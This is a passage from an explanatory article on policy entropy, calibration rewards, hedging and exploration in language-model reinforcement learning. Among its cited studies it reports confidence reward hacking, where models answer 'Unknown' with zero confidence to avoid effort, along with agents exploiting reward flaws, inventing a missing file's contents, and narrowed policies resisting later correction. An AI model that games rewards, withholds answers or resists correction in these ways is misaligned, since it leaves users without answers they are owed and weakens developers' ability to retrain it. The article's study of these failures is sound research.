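The commenter doubted that text-davinci-002 could do this and expected it to say "yes" every time. The argument therefore holds only if a model whose answers have narrowed can still report its uncertainty, training rewards accurate reports, and users act sensibly on them.

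### Can a narrowed model still describe its uncertainty?

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of asking GPT-4o for a probability distribution. The model was asked either to draw one outcome per call, across 200 calls, or to describe the whole distribution in one response. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70–30 choice, an even choice among five numbers and two uneven choices among five options.

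The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Eight prompts that asked for single outcomes drawn from the distribution, including some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, had average distances of 0.43 to 0.52. Two prompts that asked for a description of the distribution each averaged 0.03. In one 70–30 test, the model chose A in all 200 calls but described the probabilities as 0.70 and 0.30.

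Raising the temperature can't close such a gap. For some targets, the top two logits differed by more than 14, so recovering a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the provider's maximum is 2.

Instruction tuning made sampling worse in all three model families that Jang and colleagues could compare with their base models. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and the tuned Llama model did better than its base on the 70–30 choice. In OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Further pretraining on code did not cause similar damage in Qwen2.5.

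They also varied the size of the tuning update directly. They multiplied the difference $\tau$ between the tuned and base weights by a factor $\alpha$ and added it to the base weights, giving a model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 exaggerate the tuning.

| Share of the update, $\alpha$ | Distance from target, OLMo-2 | Distance from target, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
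| 0 (base model) | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

These synthetic tasks are weak evidence that the model has knowledge it can't act on, because the prompts state the target distribution, and an accurate description may require little more than repeating it. A second experiment avoids this problem. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys in the role of 100 different people, and the distance between the pooled answers and the real results was 0.46. When they asked the model once for the distribution of public opinion, its description was closer, at 0.22. The description was also closer on the 25 questions that the model described worst, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

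Survey results concern other people's opinions, but to hedge, a model has to describe its own chance of being wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle that a person and GPT-4.1 solved together. The person could see the target pattern and described the pieces. The model could see 24 pieces, but not the pattern, and had to choose the one the person described.

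GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. The token naming its choice had an average probability of 0.97, with an ECE of 0.44. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, it gave its choice an average probability of 0.55, with an ECE of 0.15. The stated probabilities were therefore much better calibrated than the token probabilities, but they were hardly better at separating right choices from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.64.

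Another limitation was that the entropy of the model's stated beliefs did not always rise with its errors. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0 to 77 per cent and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. When they instead added pieces that looked like the intended one, errors rose from 19 to 50 per cent but entropy barely changed. The model often moved its belief to a single look-alike instead of spreading it over several.

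Models rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent.

### Why models hedge too little

Telling a model that it will lose points for wrong answers does little to change this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. Under the scoring rules in the prompts, a right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned none, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. The models typically declined less than 1 per cent of the time and answered more than 10 per cent of questions wrongly. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong on 10 per cent of questions averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always declines scores zero. Newer models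 may respond better.

Mohamadi and colleagues blame the training rewards. In RLVR, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

RLHF can penalize hedging more directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers about capital cities that opened in different ways. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. In the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and hedges would multiply the odds of a plain opening over a hedge by about 360.

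Human raters had a much milder preference against hedging. In the comparison datasets behind that reward model, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.0 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.5 per cent of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. These counts don't show how much the hedges themselves affected raters' choices, because hedged answers may also have been wrong more often.

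Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, controlled for this by scoring the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the top model in a widely used ranking. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones. Hedging a right answer also lowered the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 per cent.

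Reward models have a similar bias towards high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to existing responses, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale. The reward models consistently favoured the high scores, even on responses that people had rejected. The language models' stated confidence covered a fairly wide range before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

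Both groups found ways to correct the reward models. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal activation for direct answers from the average for hedged answers, then removed the resulting direction from the reward models' activations. This required no retraining. Afterwards, the reward models favoured direct answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers where they hadn't.

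Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on pairs that differed only in stated confidence. It learned to give higher scores to high confidence when people had chosen the response, and to low confidence when they had rejected it. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. However, the method teaches a model to be confident when people are likely to prefer its response, and people don't always prefer correct responses.

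### Paying for an accurate confidence

When a program can check the answers, developers can reward the stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

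$$R = z - (q - z)^2 ,$$

which is the usual right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected reward peaks when the model states the true probability.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, answer 80% likely to be right | Expected reward, answer 30% likely to be right |
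|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

An accurate report earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under the best policy, it therefore gives the same answer every time and says "80 per cent", much as the commenter wanted. But the incentive to admit a small doubt is weak. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, claiming certainty lowers the reward by only 0.04, compared with 0.49 if the chance is 30 per cent.

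Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. The table also includes an RLVR model paired with a second language model, which they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

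| Method | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and improved calibration even on subjects outside the training data, although its ECE of 0.21 on those subjects is still large. The RLVR model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The base model's was barely better, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by repeated sampling. The variation in a model's answers can therefore indicate how likely they are to be right even when the model states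 its confidence poorly.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, rewards a model for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. The expected reward for answering is $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 10 at about 91 per cent and a penalty of 100 at about 99 per cent. With no penalty, the model should always answer, as in ordinary RLVR.

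On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave wrong answers 11.4 per cent of the time after training with no penalty for wrong answers, and 6.25 per cent with a penalty of 1. The share of right answers fell by about one point, to 87.6 per cent. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75 per cent, but the model declined to answer 34 per cent of the problems and got only about 63 per cent right. Compared with training without a penalty, it lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

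In logic puzzles, a smaller model learned to decline mostly on hard problems. At a penalty of 20, it declined everything.

A stated probability lets each user decide how much risk to accept, while training a model to refuse fixes that decision in advance. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors carried a penalty. But a single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted only weakly to it, so training a separate model for each level of risk worked best.

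Some entropy was still useful, because a model with none would have declined the same puzzle every time. When a model trained with a penalty of 1 declined to answer a logic puzzle, the researchers asked it again, and sometimes it reasoned differently and reached an answer. Retrying raised its accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent.

### Several answers in one response

A model that answers only "I don't know" leaves out the alternatives it could have listed, which may be important to a doctor with an unclear case. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the confidences. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to no more than 1.

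In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to tuberculosis, 0.3 to pneumonia and 0.3 to bronchitis. This stated distribution has an entropy of 1.09 nats, but the policy's own entropy could be zero if the model writes the same list every time. Because the answer includes the probabilities, a user who asks once can see uncertainty that would otherwise appear only across repeated samples.

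On a medical dataset, the trained model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in a list of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from an RLCR model, and used about a third as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right only 43 per cent of the time, while the RLCR model's single diagnosis was right 55 per cent of the time. On programming problems, training on multiple answers raised the first answer's accuracy from 27 to 48 per cent. Puri and colleagues' method doesn't always make the first answer less accurate, but a medical user who reads only the first diagnosis could be worse off.

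### When confidence training goes wrong

A badly weighted calibration reward can make it profitable to give a wrong answer on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Suppose a developer multiplies the Brier penalty in RLCR by $k$. A model that reports its confidence accurately then expects

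$$p - k\,p(1-p) .$$

At $k = 1$, the expected reward for an honest attempt is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so it is never negative. At $k = 2$, an honest attempt at a question with a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.12. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of zero, so giving up has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50 per cent. Replacing the Brier score with log loss raises that threshold to about 65 per cent.

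Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy (%) | Accuracy, medium (%) | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| With Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| With Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| With log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

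The relative loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These responses aren't deceptive, but they withhold answers the model could have given. Calibration scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that is always wrong and always reports a confidence of 0 has an ECE of 0.

The extent of the hacking depends on the data. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost nothing with either faulty reward. On another, doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. Keeping $k$ at 1 or below removes the incentive to hack. Developers who use log loss can reduce its weight and keep stated confidences away from 0 and 1.

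Even a sound reward can fail if the model almost never states a low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5 per cent stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers received high values too. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. Training shifted probability among a few high values, which corrected the model's average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

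The cause is a lack of exploration. Training weights a confidence value's advantage by the value's current probability, as it does for outcomes in Sinha and colleagues' analysis. Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. For 0.3, the advantage times the probability is then about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, it would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. A model therefore needs entropy in its stated confidence to learn the "probably" policy by reinforcement, though not to follow it afterwards.

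Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40 per cent of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. They then train on equal numbers of responses at each target value, but the model learns reasoning only from the right ones. Starting from this fine-tuned model improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

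Damani and colleagues did get a higher AUROC from RLCR without this step. They started from a base model rather than a finished reasoning model, which may explain the difference.

### How users respond to hedges

People tend to read an answer without a hedge as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants hard trivia questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain statements about 90 per cent of the time, as often as on explicit claims of certainty. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time.

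Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In a longer game, one group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and another saw five hedged right answers. Once the hedges became accurate, the first group made the right choice 86 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent.

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people catch mistakes. They showed 210 participants recorded moves from their puzzle, and about 36 per cent of the moves were right. Participants could accept a move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions. In one, the researchers, who knew the right answers, added hedges to about half of the wrong moves. In another, they added hedges whenever the entropy of GPT-4.1's stated beliefs exceeded 1.34 nats.

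| What participants saw | Accepted right moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own entropy | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8 | 30.1 |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Precise descriptions helped even without hedging, because participants could compare them with what they had asked for. Adding well-placed hedges helped further, and participants then did about as well as those who could see the board.

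Hedges based on the model's own entropy made people more cautious about everything. When such a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 per cent. A good decision meant accepting a right move or challenging a wrong one. Participants made good decisions about 54 per cent of the time with these hedges, 56 per cent with the description alone and 67 per cent with well-placed hedges. The difference between 54 and 56 per cent is too small to show that the entropy-based hedges did harm. The study was also a hard test of these hedges, because GPT-4.1's stated beliefs were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones in this sample (AUROC 0.5, compared with 0.65 across all the recorded moves).

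## Exploration by agents, and the ability to correct them later

An agent can explore by chance or on purpose, during training or while working for a user. Policy entropy directly measures only exploration by chance.

### Kinds of exploration

Random variation comes from sampling actions from the policy. Deliberate information-seeking means choosing an action to answer a specific question, such as listing a folder's contents before editing a file.

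During training, exploration lets the learning algorithm compare the rewards of different actions and change the model's weights accordingly. In deployment the weights normally stay fixed, so what an agent discovers can affect its later behaviour only through the text in its context.

| | During training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Sixteen attempts at one task take different routes and earn different rewards | Two users make the same request and the agent handles it differently |
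| Deliberate information-seeking | The agent earns more when it reads the documentation first, so it does so more often | The agent reads the documentation before it calls an unfamiliar tool |

Suppose a file is in one of eight folders. An agent that opens folders at random, with no memory of earlier tries, has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats per choice and needs eight tries on average. An agent that opens them in a fixed order needs 4.5 tries on average, and one that runs a search command and then opens the right folder needs two actions. The last two agents have zero entropy, but so does an agent that opens the first folder over and over, which fails seven times out of eight.

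Deliberate exploration requires an estimate of the agent's uncertainty. A system that tracks several hypotheses can work out which action would best distinguish them, so it doesn't need to choose that action at random. The usual algorithms for training language models instead adjust a single policy according to the rewards of the actions it sampled, so they rely on random variation to find anything new.

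### Why training needs variation

GRPO can reinforce a behaviour only if it appears in a group of attempts at the same task. The table shows how often that happens with 16 independent attempts per group.

| Probability per attempt | Groups of 16 that include it | Average number of groups until it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

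A single successful attempt can be enough for a strong update. If one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt gets a learning signal of +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, the signal is zero.

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce good behaviour that the model never samples. Suppose developers reward an agent for stopping and reporting when a file it needs is missing. If the agent instead invents the file's contents in all but one of a million cases, it will almost never receive the reward, and training will hardly change the habit. For the same reason, a penalty can't remove bad behaviour that occurs in deployment but never in training.

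Developers can write examples of a rare behaviour and use supervised fine-tuning first, rather than wait for the behaviour to turn up. Before calibration training, Wang, Luo and colleagues used this method to get reasoning models to state low confidence.

More exploration helps only to the extent that the reward is correct, because variation also uncovers unwanted behaviour. If an agent exploits a flaw in the reward in one of every 1,000 attempts, a run with 10,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each will contain about 160 exploits, all of them highly rewarded.

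### Agents that kept their entropy

If this reasoning is correct, agents that lose their entropy early should learn less. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. The agent reads the output of its code and continues, for up to 30 turns in training. The training reward is the share of automatic checks that the final state passes, but in evaluation the final state has to pass all of them.

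Two of their methods hold entropy near its starting level. ADAPO raises DAPO's upper clipping limit when entropy is too low and reduces it when entropy is too high. REPO-R changes the advantage $A$ of each sampled token according to its probability $\pi$:

$$A' = \begin{cases} A\,(1 - \zeta \ln \pi) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A\,(1 + \zeta \ln \pi) & \text{if } A < 0 . \end{cases}$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, a good token with a probability of 0.01 gets a 23 per cent larger reward signal, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets a signal only 0.5 per cent larger. A bad token with a probability of 0.01 gets a 23 per cent smaller penalty. The training program doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level.

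The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, on AppWorld's normal and harder test sets. RLOO makes only one update per batch of attempts, while the other methods reuse each batch.

| Method | 8B: entropy change | 8B: normal / hard (%) | 32B: entropy change | 32B: normal / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | 46 / 21 | −57% | 67 / 46 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | −6% | 48 / 26 | +27% | 71 / 49 |
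| REPO-R | −9% | 49 / 25 | +7% | 73 / 54 |
| DAPO | +40% | 51 / 28 | +298% | 73 / 52 |
| ADAPO | −2% | 53 / 30 | +102% | 78 / 58 |
| RLOO | +4% | 53 / 32 | −36% | 77 / 61 |

GRPO lost the most entropy and did worst in this table at both sizes. Among the other methods, more entropy didn't mean better results. At 32B, DAPO's entropy roughly quadrupled, yet it scored lower than ADAPO, and RLOO did best on the hard tasks after losing a third of its entropy. Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than entropy at the end, which would make sense if the model needs to explore while it is still learning. The smaller differences are within run-to-run variation.

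The advantage disappeared on competition mathematics. The 8B models all solved between 43 and 47 per cent of AIME 2024, although their entropy changes ranged from −47 to +158 per cent. At 32B, GRPO scored 51 per cent and ADAPO 46. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen-3 models had already been heavily trained for such problems, which would leave little to discover.

A model's initial ability also mattered on AppWorld. The Qwen-3 models completed fewer than 10 per cent of the normal tasks before training, while the older Qwen2.5-32B completed nearly 40 per cent. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, its entropy collapsed only with RLOO, but it still reached 72 per cent with that method, close to the 73 to 75 per cent it reached with the others. Exploration seems to matter most when a model has to find behaviour it rarely shows before training.

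Rounding contributed to some entropy collapses. Common training software stored the logarithms of token probabilities in a coarse 16-bit format, which made the ratios used for clipping slightly too large on average, so rare good tokens hit the upper limit too early. The rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1 per cent of tokens, but when the researchers corrected it and trained in a more precise format, DAPO's entropy on the 8B model rose instead of collapsing. Two groups using the same algorithm could therefore see opposite entropy trends because of their software.

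### Collapse and swings in long tasks

The search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 shows how entropy collapse stops learning. Verma (2026) reports in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that the agent kept returning to the same search queries and first guesses, so the attempts in each group became alike. Their rewards became alike too, which left GRPO with almost no differences to learn from. The run didn't crash, and further training only reinforced the narrow policy.

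A later version of the agent used Clip-Cov, and its entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, as entropy fell, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one question set and 5.6 on another. Verma concludes that a controlled decline can be productive. The evidence is weak, because each set had only 36 questions and the gains amount to three and two more correct answers. When Verma tested the step-750 model on 500 questions per set, it scored 7 and 11 points lower than on the small sets.

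Entropy can also swing up and down. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, which simulate science experiments and household tasks in text. A task can take more than 30 turns, and the agent receives a reward only at the end. With PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, entropy fluctuated severely while rewards stagnated.

They first tried a larger entropy bonus on early turns, where the agent should explore, and a smaller one on late turns, where it should finish the task. This barely changed the entropy of either, because the same weights produce the actions on every turn. Their final method, EPO, combines a bonus over the whole task with a penalty on tokens whose entropy $H$ leaves a band around the average $\bar H$ of earlier training steps:

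$$\max(0,\; \kappa_l \bar H - H) + \max(0,\; H - \kappa_r \bar H).$$

If $\bar H$ is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2 times that value (0.4 to 0.6), a token with an entropy of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.3. A token with an entropy of 0.01 gets a penalty of 0.39, even if it only completes a word and should have low entropy, so the lower edge of the band needs to be chosen carefully.

| Benchmark and algorithm | Average success without EPO (%) | Average success with EPO (%) |
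|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4 | 96.8 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3 | 75.8 |

These figures are for tasks like those in training, and the results on less familiar tasks were similar. EPO greatly raised success in only one of the four cases. On ALFWorld with PPO, the best score fell from 95.8 to 85.4 per cent, though the average rose slightly. The results support steady entropy more than high entropy. In the run Xu and colleagues present as an example of stable training, entropy fell smoothly from 1.2 to 0.3 nats while rewards kept rising.

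### Adapting without randomness

A policy can have zero entropy in every situation and still behave differently from one situation to the next. Suppose an agent receives two kinds of request equally often. It can undo the effects of one kind but not the other, and it should proceed with the first and ask for confirmation before the second. If $X$ is the situation and $A$ the action, the overall variety of the agent's actions splits into two parts:

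$$H(A) = I(X;A) + H(A \mid X).$$

Policy entropy measures the last term, the entropy within a situation. The other term, the mutual information $I(X;A)$, measures how much the action depends on the situation.

| Policy | Entropy within a situation | Mutual information | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceeds | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Chooses at random | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| Chooses correctly 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.37 | 90% |
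| Always chooses correctly | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |

The most rigid policy and the best one both have zero entropy. Only the mutual information separates them.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) applied the same split to the reasoning that agents write before they act. They trained small models, mostly Qwen2.5-3B, on puzzles, navigation, mathematics and other tasks. An earlier paper, *RAGEN* (2025), had listed degraded reasoning among the problems of agent training.

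To estimate mutual information, Wang and colleagues computed how likely each piece of reasoning was under every prompt in the batch. If reasoning depends on the task, it should usually be most likely under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, generic reasoning would be matched to the right prompt only by chance, or 1.6 per cent of the time. In ordinary training runs, this matching accuracy declined early while entropy stayed high, and the success rate fell later. The agents wrote varied text that had less and less to do with the task, a pattern the researchers call template collapse.

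They trace this to tasks on which every attempt earns about the same reward. Such tasks provide almost no information about which reasoning works, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still act on them, in the same way for every task, so an entropy bonus can contribute to the problem. To remedy this, they train at each step only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. With PPO, this raised the model's best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent.

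In another test on Sokoban, a model trained only on the quarter of tasks with the most varied rewards solved 21.1 per cent, while one trained only on the quarter with the least varied rewards solved 11.0 per cent. Their entropies were similar, at 2.02 and 1.87. Across runs with different settings, success had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the best measure of mutual information and between −0.11 and −0.14 with entropy.

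A correlation of 0.39 is still moderate. In one experiment, the researchers kept all the tasks but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, and success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent even though the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The measure also covers only the reasoning text. An agent could write the same generic sentences every time and still choose its actions according to the situation.

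During deployment, an agent with a deterministic policy can still adapt to new situations if it uses its context well. If a software update breaks the agent's usual command, repeating the command will fail every time, but a capable agent can read the error message and choose another without any randomness. Random variation is much harder to replace when developers want to change the policy itself through more reinforcement learning.

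### Correcting a model after its policy has narrowed

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that when entropy gets close to zero, a model's behaviour becomes "resistant to updates from training data". They trained a 7B reasoning model on mathematics and code with one, two or four updates per batch. With two or four updates, entropy became very small within a few steps, and test performance then no longer improved consistently. With one update, entropy declined gradually, and the model improved more slowly but ended up performing better.

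A simple calculation shows why a narrow policy responds slowly to new rewards. Suppose an agent's usual procedure used to work every time but now works only half the time, while an alternative always works. The agent chooses the alternative with probability $p$. Under the equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for plain expected reward, the logarithm of the alternative's odds grows at a rate of $p(1-p)$. The training time until both procedures are equally likely is then

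$$T = \frac{1-p}{p} - \frac{p}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p} .$$

| Starting probability of the better procedure | Training time to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 |

Lowering the better procedure's starting probability from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the correction take about 40 times as long. The calculation assumes a separate logit for each procedure and very small steps, and GRPO's scaling of rewards would change the numbers. The delay arises because the model rarely tries the better procedure, so training rarely rewards it. This can happen even if the model has no goal of keeping its old behaviour.

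Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness. When developers supply an example whose next token has probability $p$, the loss pushes that token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$, which is close to its maximum when the token is rare. At $p = 0.001$, the push is 0.999, compared with an expected push of about 0.0005 from the rewards in the example above. Demonstrations may therefore correct a narrow policy that is hard to correct with rewards. The difficulty remains for behaviour that developers can recognize but can't demonstrate, such as an unusually good solution to a problem they can't solve themselves.

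The same asymmetry applies to harmful changes. A model that almost never gives dangerous help will learn to give it only slowly from a bad reward, but training on examples of dangerous answers would change it a lot. Low entropy therefore gives little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model on text of their choice.

Petrenko and colleagues tested later training directly by training Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics, then continuing to train the best version on AppWorld. They also ran the two stages in reverse order. In both cases, models trained with GRPO did worse in the second stage than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R, which had kept more entropy.

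This is the most direct evidence that lost entropy makes a model harder to retrain, but it doesn't isolate entropy as the cause. Each model appears to have been trained with the same algorithm in both stages, and GRPO also did worse than the other two when used to train on AppWorld alone. A cleaner test would use the same algorithm to train both the narrow and the varied model in the second stage. None of these studies tested a safety correction. The second stage taught a new skill, while a safety correction usually has to replace an existing habit.

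Besides entropy, a KL penalty can hinder later training. In a second stage of training, He and colleagues found that a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ pulled the policy back towards the reference model, and performance on AIME 2024 hardly improved. They trained all their released models without the penalty.

### Planning and actions that cannot be undone

An agent with predictable actions can take on plans that are worthwhile only if it finishes them. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for moving a database but loses 20 if it stops halfway and leaves the database offline. If it finishes with probability $q$, starting is worthwhile only when $10q - 20(1-q) > 0$, or $q > 2/3$. An agent that sticks to the plan with probability 0.95 at each of ten later steps finishes 60 per cent of the time, so it shouldn't start. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the completion rate to 90 per cent, which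 makes starting worthwhile.

This is a benefit of low entropy that tests of single answers don't capture. It may also help explain why chat models settle on a subject so early in a response, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found, since an early commitment makes the rest easier to predict. But only variation between incompatible plans does harm here. An agent can phrase its steps differently, or reorder them where the order doesn't matter, and still finish. It can also write its plan into its context, so that the initial choice of plan can vary but the later steps follow from it.

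A model with low policy entropy may be certain of each action when it takes it, but still unable to predict that action many turns earlier. Policy entropy measures the spread of the next action given everything the model has processed so far. An action twenty turns away may depend on search results and error messages that don't exist yet.

The argument against random variation is strongest when an agent can't undo its actions. Suppose an agent should archive old customer records, and its policy gives archiving a probability of 0.98 and deletion 0.02. Over 1,000 customers, sampling from this policy deletes about 20 sets of records, which another attempt can't restore, while always taking the likelier action deletes none. Moves in Sokoban can also be irreversible, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, and one box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In training,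 though, this only means one failed attempt before the program resets the board.

Always taking the most likely action is also risky. If the policy wrongly prefers deletion, the agent will delete all 1,000 sets of records, and every copy of the agent will make the same mistake. Randomness would save some of the records, but the agent could save all of them by first looking up the retention rules or asking for confirmation. This kind of deliberate information-seeking doesn't require entropy.

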